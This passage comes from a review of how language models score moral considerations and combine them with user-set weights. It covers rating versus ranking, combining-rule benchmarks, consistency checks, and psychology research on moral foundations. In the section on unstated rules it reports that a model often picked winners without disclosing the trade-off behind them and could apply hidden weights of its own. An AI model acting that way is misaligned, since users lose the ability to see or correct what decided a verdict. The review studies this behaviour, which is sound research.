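In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim and colleagues compared the unstable direct ratings described earlier with rankings, using 10,000 short texts for each value. They used a formula to convert the rankings into scores on the same scale as the ratings, from −10 to +10.

| Measure | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance between models on the same text | 12.6 | 2.1 |
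| Average gap between the highest and lowest score | 7.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Texts whose score changed sign between models | 48% | 29% |
| Average change when the prompt was reworded | 3.6 points | 2.3 points |
| Agreement with human labels on the sign | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with human labels on which of two texts ranks higher | 77.4% | 84.2% |

The models mostly compared two texts at a time, and each text went through at least 30 comparisons with randomly chosen opponents. The formula assumes that every text has a hidden strength, s, and that text A beats text B with this probability:

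e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B))

It then finds the strengths that best fit all the results.

Comparing texts makes the scores more stable because models differ more in how they use the scale than in how they order the texts. Suppose one model rates three texts +5, +1 and −3, and a harsher model rates them +2, −2 and −6. The middle text's rating changes sign, but both models put the texts in the same order. *VALUEFLOW* uses only the order, so the second model's harshness doesn't affect the scores.

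*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) supports this explanation in a different setting. Comparing papers with each other matched human scores better than rating them one by one, but the advantage disappeared after a correction for where each method placed its scores on the scale. If the same is true of values, correcting each model's scale might work nearly as well as ranking and take much less compute.

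Part of the improvement in *VALUEFLOW* may also come from pooling many comparisons. A single rating is noisy even when the model and prompt stay the same. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had models rate each answer ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the model's most frequent score.

A single comparison isn't necessarily steadier than a single rating. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models rated pairs of answers whose average ratings differed by less than 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. When forced to choose, the models still picked winners, and the winner often changed when the researchers repeated the question. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that an assertive, long-winded or flattering style swayed comparisons more than ratings. *Who can we trust?* (2026) notes that comparisons can also form cycles, in which A beats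 B, B beats C and C beats A. Kim and colleagues' formula gives the three texts in a cycle similar scores, which is reasonable if they are about equally strong.

A ranking has no zero point, so it doesn't show where support turns into opposition. Kim and colleagues roughly balanced the texts that supported the value against those that opposed it, then set zero at the average. In a collection of mostly supportive texts, a mildly supportive one would get a negative score. This matters a great deal in a weighted sum, where the sign of the score determines whether a weight raises or lowers the total.

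In a study with 25 people, the ranked scores differed from people's own ratings by 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.1 to 4.2 points for four models that rated the texts directly. These scores measured how strongly a text expresses a value. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on scores for how a consideration bears on an action.

### What an unstable score does to a verdict

Suppose Ana gives autonomy a weight of 2, which makes the total −0.63 and the verdict "don't tell". Autonomy's valence is −0.8 on a scale from −1 to +1, where the average change of 3.6 points under rewording equals 0.36. If a rewording moved the valence that far towards zero, the total would rise to +0.02 and the verdict would flip. With ranking, the average change is 0.23, which would raise the total only to −0.22 and leave the verdict the same.

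A changed sign is a more serious error, because increasing the weight then moves the total in the wrong direction. If autonomy's valence came out as +0.8, raising its weight from 1 to 2 would raise the total from +1.53 to +2.25. Many of the sign changes in *VALUEFLOW* probably involved texts rated close to zero, where a change from +0.5 to −0.5 hardly matters, but the average gap of 7.1 points between the highest and lowest ratings suggests that many others were larger.

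Ranking also does not ensure that scores for different values share a scale. Kim and colleagues fitted the scores for each value separately and warn against reading them as one common scale. A score of +5 for autonomy shows how a text compares with other texts about autonomy, and it need not represent the same amount as +5 for well-being. To set sensible weights, a user therefore needs to see what high and low scores look like for each value.

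Ranking a new text against texts with known scores, as Kim and colleagues did to measure steering, takes few comparisons. Three rounds with five reference texts each gave a score within a point of the one from many more comparisons. A moral scorer could use the same method, with a model comparing how strongly autonomy counts against telling the doctor with how strongly it counts against reading a teenager's diary or forcing surgery on a patient. This would take several calls to the model for each consideration.

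### Whether models follow the rule

Pan and colleagues built *TradeoffBench* to test whether models follow a combining rule when the scores are beyond doubt. Its tasks are simple, such as deciding which of 66 and 11 is larger. Each answer passes or fails on five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In the main test, the models saw only a list of which answer did better on each criterion, such as "same, A, same, B, same".

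The rule was to pick an answer only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on some criterion, the model had to reply that the criteria didn't settle the matter. The model was not allowed to use weights, priorities or majority votes.

Six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all without reasoning, handled each of the 2,855 cases that had no conflict. In the 1,345 conflicts, they still picked winners, at rates from 9% for Mistral Small to 81% for GLM-4. Of these 2,233 picks, only 577 went to the same answer when the researchers swapped A and B. All 577 favoured the answer that did better on more criteria, although the prompt had banned this majority rule. The other picks depended on which answer came first.

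When each criterion favours one answer, the other or neither, a majority vote gives the same result as a weighted sum with equal weights. A model that defaults to the answer favoured by the majority of criteria therefore weights them equally without being instructed to.

Reasoning almost eliminated the problem. With reasoning on, three models judged every possible pattern of five criteria, in three formats and both orders. They broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts. In one, the model overlooked a criterion. In the other, it identified the four-to-one split but still picked the majority's choice. With reasoning off, the same models broke the rule in up to 79% of judgments, depending on the model and the format.

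This task is easier than numeric reweighting because it requires no arithmetic. Pan and colleagues didn't test whether a model can multiply several weights by their scores, add the products and follow the result. GPT-4o didn't follow the result in one *DecisionFlow* example, but that model is now two years old.

### When nobody states a rule

Pan and colleagues also gave GPT-6.1-sol, a leading model, the full text of the answers. It judged 200 conflicts in both orders, for a total of 400 judgments. With the rule in the prompt, it never picked a winner. In another version, they asked it to compare the answers on each criterion and then overall, but didn't tell it how to trade one criterion against another. It picked a winner in 176 judgments (44%), although it could still reply that the criteria didn't settle the matter.

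In 119 of those (29.8% of all 400), it never stated the trade-off behind its choice, even though its own comparison of the criteria showed a conflict every time. Picking a winner broke no instruction, but a reader couldn't tell which priorities had decided the result.

The model's choice of winners again suggested that it was counting the criteria on which each answer did better. When one answer did better on more criteria, the model either picked that answer or picked no winner. It picked that answer in 66% of judgments when the criteria split two to one and in 96% when they split four to one. When they split one to one, it picked a winner in only 5% of judgments.

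If models judge by adding up moral considerations with equal weights, overlapping items on a list will distort their verdicts.

Models also don't seem to have a fixed set of weights that a user could discover. When the six smaller models only had to choose the better answer, they picked one in at least 97% of conflicts. For each model, Pan and colleagues looked for the single set of weights that explained the most choices, but even that set left between 13% and 32% of them unexplained. Some of the misfit probably arises because the models tend to favour an answer for its position, which no set of weights can represent.

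### Adding up in code or in the model

Code applies the weights exactly and takes almost no compute once the scores exist. But with current reasoning models, using code changes few verdicts when the rule is simple. In one of Pan and colleagues' tests, models scored ordinary chatbot answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and applied the rule themselves. Applying the rule in code to the same scores would have changed seven of about 1,400 verdicts for Qwen3-8B and none for the newer Qwen3.8-27B.

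Leaving the verdict to code didn't make the scores better. GPT-6.1-sol's scores agreed with a human rater's 52.2% of the time when it gave only scores and 51.7% when it also gave a verdict, a difference well within the margin of error. Both percentages give equal weight to each combination of criterion and human label.

Most of the remaining problems come from the scores. Pan and colleagues selected 23 conflicts in which four people agreed on which answer was better on each criterion. With the rule in the prompt, GPT-6.1-sol still picked a winner in 16 of 45 judgments. It applied the rule correctly every time, but its own scores showed no conflict where the four people saw one. Code applying the rule to those scores would have picked the same winners.

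The better reason to use code is that Ana can inspect and change the weights. If she supplies none, the code can return no verdict, whereas a model may use weights of its own without telling her.

### Six checks for a reweighting system

A weighted sum has several properties that a tester can check without knowing the right moral answer. The examples use Ana's case with equal weights, where the total is +0.09 and the verdict is to tell the doctor.

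| Check | Expected result | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Raise one weight | The total moves towards the side that the consideration favours, in proportion to the increase | Autonomy at 1.5 gives −0.27 |
| Set a weight to zero | The total is the same as if the consideration were not on the list | Autonomy at 0 gives +0.81 |
| Rescale all weights | The verdict stays the same | All weights at 10 give +0.90, still "tell" |
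| Split a consideration in two | The total stays the same if the two parts have the original scores and share the original weight | Two parts of autonomy at 0.5 each give +0.09 |
| Reverse the action | Every valence changes sign, and so does the total | "Ana does not tell the doctor" gives −0.09 |
| Reorder the list | The scores and the total stay the same | Any order gives +0.09 |

Nobody seems to have published results of these checks on a system that scores moral considerations and adds up the scores. The closest tests used prompts, moral verdicts without scores, or scores for something other than morality.

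Tests that raise a weight, set it to zero or rescale all the weights can reuse the existing scores. If code adds up the weighted scores, these tests can fail only because of a bug, or because the model was shown the weights and scored the case again. They are more informative when the weights are given to the model in the prompt. A model should give the same answer to "autonomy 6, health 3, honesty 1" as to "autonomy 0.6, health 0.3, honesty 0.1", but there is apparently no published test of this.

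A system can also pass these tests when its weights make hardly any difference. *DistressBench* (2026) scores chatbots on how well they support people in a crisis, using weights set by clinicians. Replacing these with equal weights moved no chatbot by more than two places in the ranking, and the leader stayed first through 200 rounds of random changes to the weights. This stability is reassuring for a ranking averaged over many tasks, although individual verdicts could still have changed. Someone who buys a system with adjustable weights should also count how many verdicts change when the weights do.

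**Splitting a consideration.** This check needs new scores for the two parts, so it can fail even if the code is right. In the nearest test, Kim and colleagues prompted models to reject either conformity or its two components, and the results were very different. The same change made little difference for benevolence, where the average scores were −3.3 for the whole value and −3.7 for its components. A moral scorer might be just as sensitive to how someone divides some values.

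In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested how models' moral verdicts change when the proposed action is reversed. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas and asked whether they agreed with a proposal, worded as either "They should" or "They should not" do something. Four small open models agreed with the action 24% of the time but disagreed with the prohibition 77% of the time. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), which uses the same two wordings, gives "They should NOT rob the store" as an example of a statement that small models tend to reject.

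Someone could reject both wordings because the action is allowed but not required, but Elkins and Chun found only one such response among 198 hand-labelled ones. They also found that the forced choice between "agree" and "disagree" overstated how often models endorsed the action, so the true swing is smaller than the percentages. Commercial models were mostly steadier, and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was 57% less sensitive to the wording than the non-reasoning version.

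If a scorer overlooked the word "not", "Ana does not tell the doctor" would get the same scores as "Ana tells the doctor". Both totals would be +0.09, and the system would recommend both. A tester should first check whether the signs reverse, since some considerations needn't have exactly opposite scores for the two statements. Generosity, for instance, supports giving to charity more strongly than it opposes keeping the money.

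*OMIT the Action* (2026) includes a prompt for a different kind of reversal, in which the model imagines the same dilemma with the default swapped. In Ana's case, the doctor would find out automatically unless Ana prevented it. A different verdict in the swapped version is not necessarily an error, because many people think doing something is morally different from letting it happen.

**Reordering the list.** Addition gives the same total in any order, but a model that scores several considerations in one reply may score them differently if they are reordered. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) had six open models grade stories, summaries and chatbot answers. Reordering the criteria changed the scores. Reordering the possible grades also changed them, because some models tended to pick the first grade listed and others the last. On the tasks with several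 competing answers, reordering the grades alone changed the top answer for 15% to 41% of prompts.

Pan and colleagues found a similar effect on verdicts. Reordering the criteria changed their six smaller models' choices 8 to 17 percentage points more often than repeating the identical prompt did. Scoring each consideration in a separate call, as Kaleido and the method of Adams and colleagues both do, avoids the problem with criteria order. For grade order, Xu and colleagues found that averaging over a few random orders was enough for most models. Three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten gave.

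## Human data on whether people differ in weights or in scores

Even perfectly consistent scores may not suit everyone. Numeric reweighting with fixed scores assumes that people who disagree see the same considerations in a case and differ only in how much weight they give each one. Human data only partly support this. Some doctors seem to weigh values differently, but doctors also disagree about which values a case involves. In ratings of chatbot answers, many people's verdicts depended on their own scores in a way that changing the weights could not reproduce.

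Suppose Ana's brother agrees that she shouldn't tell the doctor. Ana gives autonomy a weight of 2, which brings her total to −0.63. Her brother gives every consideration a weight of 1, but he expects their father to stop seeing the doctor if Ana tells. He therefore puts well-being's valence at +0.4 instead of +0.9, and his total is −0.36. They may still disagree about whether to take their father's car keys when he has been drinking. Ana's extra weight on autonomy still counts against taking the keys, but her brother's prediction about the doctor is no longer relevant.

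A weight can reproduce a difference in scores only if the scores differ by the same ratio in every case. If her brother's relevance scores for autonomy were always half the model's, halving the weight on autonomy would give exactly his totals. But his doubt is about one doctor and one patient, so a weight of 0.44 on well-being would reproduce his total here and also make well-being count for less in every other question he asks.

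### Different foundations or different victims

Psychologists disagree about whether political disagreement on moral questions comes from differences in weights or in scores. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) argued in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* that liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives rely more evenly on those two plus loyalty, authority and purity. In their first study, 1,613 adults rated how relevant 15 considerations were to their judgments of right and wrong. Liberals gave higher ratings than conservatives to considerations of care and fairness, and lower ratings to the rest.

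This fits numeric reweighting well, because a liberal and a conservative could share a list of considerations and weight them differently. *Spanning our differences*, an article on moral disagreement in medicine, describes Haidt's findings as a battle over relative weight. The weights would differ by degree, since people of all political views rated care and fairness as very relevant, and liberals on average did not rate loyalty, authority or purity as irrelevant.

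Haidt and Graham (2007), in *When Morality Opposes Justice*, had made the stronger claim that conservatives have many concerns that liberals "simply do not recognize as moral concerns". A weighted sum can handle this too, since a weight of zero has the same effect as a relevance of zero. However, if the model's list of considerations includes only care and fairness, a conservative user has no loyalty score to weight.

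In one of the 2009 studies, Graham and colleagues asked people how much money they would need to do things like kick a dog in the head or renounce their citizenship. The highest answer was "never for any amount of money". As the theory predicted, conservatives required more money to violate loyalty, authority and purity. But when the analysis controlled for religious attendance, age, gender and education, they also required slightly more to violate care and fairness, which the theory did not predict.

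*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes three studies in which liberals were more sensitive than conservatives to an action's consequences, but the two groups were equally sensitive to moral rules. That looks like a difference in weights, although someone who expects an action to do less good would also respond less to its consequences. Graham and colleagues had earlier suspected that conservatives are more reluctant to trade moral rules for anything, but these studies don't support that. If it were true, part of the disagreement would be about prohibitions, which a weighted sum can't represent.

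Kurt Gray and his colleagues reject the idea of separate moral foundations. In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin et al., 2026), they draw on 12 studies to argue that everyone condemns acts that seem to harm someone vulnerable, but people disagree about who is vulnerable. They looked at four clusters of possible victims: the environment, groups outside the centre of power (such as undocumented immigrants), powerful people (such as police officers), and the divine (such as God or the Bible). Liberals saw large differences in vulnerability between groups, while conservatives saw smaller ones.

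These assumptions usually explained the link between politics and moral judgment better than moral foundations did. Changing them experimentally also changed people's moral evaluations. In a summary from the University at Buffalo (2026), the researchers suggest that efforts to reduce political conflict may work better if they address perceptions of vulnerability rather than try to change people's values. In numeric reweighting, this corresponds to changing the scores rather than the weights.

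If Gray's group is right, one weight on harm won't reproduce political disagreement. Suppose a model and two people score how strongly harm counts against two actions, with these invented numbers:

| | Deporting a family | Insulting a police officer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Liberal | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Conservative | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The system would have to multiply the model's first and second scores by 1.5 and 0.33 to match the liberal, and by 0.5 and 1.67 to match the conservative. Splitting harm into "harm to immigrants" and "harm to police officers" would solve the problem by giving each its own weight. But users would then have to set a weight for every group that might come up.

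An earlier version of the research, Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues' *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, argues against moral foundations. The standard questionnaire asks about patriotism, obedience to traditional authorities and sexual purity, so conservatives score higher on loyalty, authority and purity. Other research has found that liberals care more than conservatives about obeying authorities they respect, such as environmentalists. Loyalty and authority also correlate at 0.88, which suggests that the questionnaire hardly separates them. A formula that weighted them separately might therefore count much the same concern twice.

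Womick and colleagues also call the theory circular, because it uses people's answers about sex and religion to explain their judgments about sex and religion. They regard an assumption about vulnerability as a belief about the world with no moral content. But their own measure may also be partly circular, because they ask whether someone is especially vulnerable to "mistreatment" and "victimization", and both words imply wrongdoing. A person who already thinks the country treats immigrants unjustly could agree for that reason.

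*The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* tested the two kinds of explanation together by varying the political leanings of the group that the moral statements were about. Conservatives endorsed loyalty, authority and purity more than liberals did even when the group was politically moderate, so the group's politics don't fully explain the difference. But when the group was conservative, conservatives in one of the two studies endorsed care more strongly than liberals did, reversing the usual pattern. People seem to differ both in their values and in how they apply them to particular groups, and a system that changed only the weights would miss the second difference.

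### Replacing one person's scores with other people's

The clearest test of shared scores uses MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each pair of chatbot answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also said which answer was better overall. Pan and colleagues applied the rule from *TradeoffBench* to these scores, so an answer won only if no criterion favoured the other one. They compared the result with one rater's overall choice, first using that rater's own scores and then using the other three raters' average scores.

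| Scores used | Verdicts that went against the rater's choice | Share of 2,707 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's own | 16 | 0.6% |
| Average of the other three raters | 780 | 28.8% |

No set of positive weights could have corrected those 780 verdicts. For example, suppose the other raters find answer A more helpful and see no difference in truthfulness or harmlessness. A then wins with any positive weight on helpfulness. If this rater finds B more helpful and prefers it, only different scores will give the right verdict.

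When Pan and colleagues replaced a rater's own scores with those of a single other rater, disagreement rose by 29.4 percentage points on 2,175 comparisons, so averaging did not cause the problem. Of the 80 raters, 73 had fewer errors with their own scores, and the other seven had the same number either way.

The result probably overstates how differently people see the answers. Someone who likes an answer overall may score it higher on every criterion, which would make their own scores match their verdict almost automatically. Some of the disagreement between raters must also be carelessness or chance. Having the same raters score the answers again on another day would show how much.

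The rule also decides only comparisons where weights can't matter, so the audit shows that scores differ but not how much weights do. There is some evidence that weights mattered less for these raters, since inferring each person's weights from a few choices settled only about 2% more of the comparisons. However, so few choices reveal little about anyone's weights.

All of this concerns chatbot answers, not moral cases. How helpful an answer is depends on what the reader wanted from it. People might agree either more or less about whether telling the doctor goes against a father's autonomy than about whether an answer is helpful.

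### Recovering weights from doctors' choices

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 US physicians 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. They estimated how much weight each physician gave to autonomy, beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm to the patient) and justice.

Each option has a label for each value: +1 if it promotes the value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. The physicians never saw these labels. For each value, the researchers subtracted the second option's label from the first's, then used a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

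log-odds of choosing the first option = Σ (weight × difference)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first option's probability to the second's. A total of zero means the physician is equally likely to choose either option, and a positive total means the first is more likely.

In one case, a physician must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital involuntarily. The hold promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. To work through the formula, suppose that discharging the patient has the opposite label on every value, and that a physician has these invented weights:

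| Value | Hold | Discharge | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| Beneficence | +1 | −1 | +2 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| Nonmaleficence | +1 | −1 | +2 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| Justice | −1 | +1 | −2 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The total is −0.4, so the physician has a 40% chance of choosing the hold. If the weight on autonomy were 1.3, the total would be −1.4 and the chance would be 20%.

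The researchers estimated a physician's weights by looking for the four numbers that best explained the physician's 50 choices. One choice is weak evidence of the weights, because a physician who discharges this patient may be moved by autonomy or by justice. Other cases set the values against each other in different combinations, which helps separate their effects.

Chandak and colleagues then converted the weights into percentages that add up to 100. The invented weights would give autonomy 67%, beneficence 21%, nonmaleficence 7% and justice 5%. The conversion exaggerates the differences, since autonomy's weight is 8 times that of justice but its percentage is about 14 times that of justice. A system that computes verdicts should therefore use the fitted weights, not the percentages.

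The choices of 11 of the 25 physicians were clearly inconsistent with equal weights. At the 5% threshold the researchers used, chance alone would produce about one such result. The other 14 may also have unequal weights that 50 choices were too few to reveal. The physicians did disagree about what to do. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option.

The method assumes that every physician sees the case as the labels describe it. Suppose a physician thinks the psychiatric patient is too ill to make the decision, so holding him doesn't violate his autonomy. If she chooses the hold, the method assigns her a low weight for autonomy, even though she may care about it a great deal. A recovered weight can therefore reflect a disagreement about scores.

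Such disagreements were common. Eight physicians labelled the cases again without seeing the original labels, and any two of them agreed only 59% of the time on average. Most of their disagreements (83%) were about whether an option affected a value at all, rather than whether it promoted or violated the value.

The new labels changed the recovered priorities. Chandak and colleagues had also estimated weights for 12 language models. When they re-estimated the weights from the same choices with the new labels, only six models kept the same top value, and only two kept the same order of all four values. There was much less change in which models were closest to the physicians. Recovered weights therefore seem better for comparing decision-makers than for identifying what any one of them values most.

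The eight physicians who labelled the cases were not among the 25 who made the choices, so it isn't clear how much the 25 differed in weights and how much in scores. A study could have each physician both label and choose, then test whether her own labels predict her held-out choices better than shared labels do. If they predicted much better, fixed scores would be a poor basis for reproducing her judgments.

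### Where a value profile can come from

Making 50 choices took each physician about an hour, which is more than most users would accept. A questionnaire is faster, but people may not know what drives their judgments. Graham and colleagues describe relevance ratings as people's theories about themselves. In their second study, 2,212 people were assigned different sets of questions, some about the relevance of each kind of consideration and some about whether they agreed with specific moral statements. The table shows how strongly being conservative predicted each answer, with age, gender, income and education held constant. Negative numbers mean liberals scored higher.

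| Foundation | Rated relevance | Agreement with moral statements |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.27 | −0.32 |
| Fairness | −0.36 | −0.43 |
| Loyalty | +0.11 | +0.67 |
| Authority | +0.39 | +0.62 |
| Purity | +0.38 | +0.57 |

Liberals and conservatives rated loyalty as almost equally relevant, but they differed a great deal in their judgments about it. A system that took its weights from the relevance ratings would miss most of that difference. The loyalty statements measured these judgments only roughly, though, because people's answers to one statement poorly predicted their answers to the others.

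Russo and colleagues built their profiles by counting how often people mention a value, but people may mention a value in order to question it. Graham and colleagues counted words in 69 Unitarian sermons and 34 Southern Baptist ones. The Unitarians, who are more liberal, used words related to loyalty more than twice as often as the Baptists. Raters who read the passages found that Unitarians often used these words to question group loyalty or to praise independence.

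Group labels require no questions, but they are a poor guide to any one person's values. In the first of the 2009 studies, political identity predicted the relevance ratings with an average coefficient of 0.25, which leaves most of the variation between people unexplained. A label can also bring in values the user doesn't want. Libertarians in the study about money were more willing than liberals or conservatives to violate all five foundations, including care. If Ana asks for a libertarian's answer because she values autonomy, an accurate answer might also show less concern about harm. Labels are often inaccurate as well. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* reports that people asked to answer as a typical liberal or conservative exaggerate the differences between the two groups.

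A verbal value profile can be tailored to one person. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) had one language model read some of a person's past answers and write a short description of the values behind them, such as "social justice, equality; pro-immigration stance". A second model then used it to predict the person's other answers. Sorensen compared this with giving the second model demographic details, the past answers themselves, or no information about the person.

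Profiles predicted people's answers better than demographics did in four of the five datasets that allowed the comparison, although two of the five were small and gave noisy results. The exception was a US opinion survey in which party affiliation was a strong predictor. Groups of people with similar profiles also predicted answers much better than demographic groups of the same size. In the four largest datasets, the best profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the past answers. On one dataset about toxic language, profiles written by two smaller models gave worse predictions than using no profile.

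These results don't show that a verbal profile would work as well in an ordinary prompt, because Sorensen trained the second model on the answers of thousands of people. The only dataset of moral judgments, which GPT-4 had generated for Kaleido, has no demographic information, so the comparison with demographics doesn't cover moral cases. Sorensen also didn't compare the profiles with numeric weights.

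### What a description can change

The best argument for prompts is that a description can change which considerations a model uses as well as how much each one counts. Ana's brother could write, "Dad left his last doctor when Mum told her about the drinking." From this, a model can infer that telling may put their father's health at risk, which no setting of the weights would convey. Similarly, a model prompted to answer as a devout Christian may treat burning a Bible as an injury to something sacred, while its usual list of considerations might contain only free speech and fire safety.

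If Gray and colleagues are right that political disagreement is mostly about who can be harmed, a persona could in principle reproduce more of that disagreement than weights can. But the model may misrepresent or exaggerate the assumptions of the group the persona represents, and the user can't easily tell whether a new verdict came from different weights or from a different assessment of the case.

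A scoring system can use the same information. Ana's brother could add what happened with the last doctor to the case description, and the model could rescore the case without knowing his priorities. The formula would then apply his weights to the new scores. But each person who sees the case differently needs a separate set of scores, so the system can no longer score the case once and try many profiles.

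Whether fixed scores are a fault also depends on what the system is for. If Ana wrongly believes her father's new medicine is safe with alcohol, she would presumably want advice that combines her weight on autonomy with the true risk. A system meant to predict what she would say needs her mistaken score instead. But evidence can't settle every disagreement about scores. Two physicians can know the same facts about a psychiatric patient and still disagree about whether his refusal of treatment is an exercise of autonomy. Fixed scores would give both the same answer to that question, whatever weights they chose.
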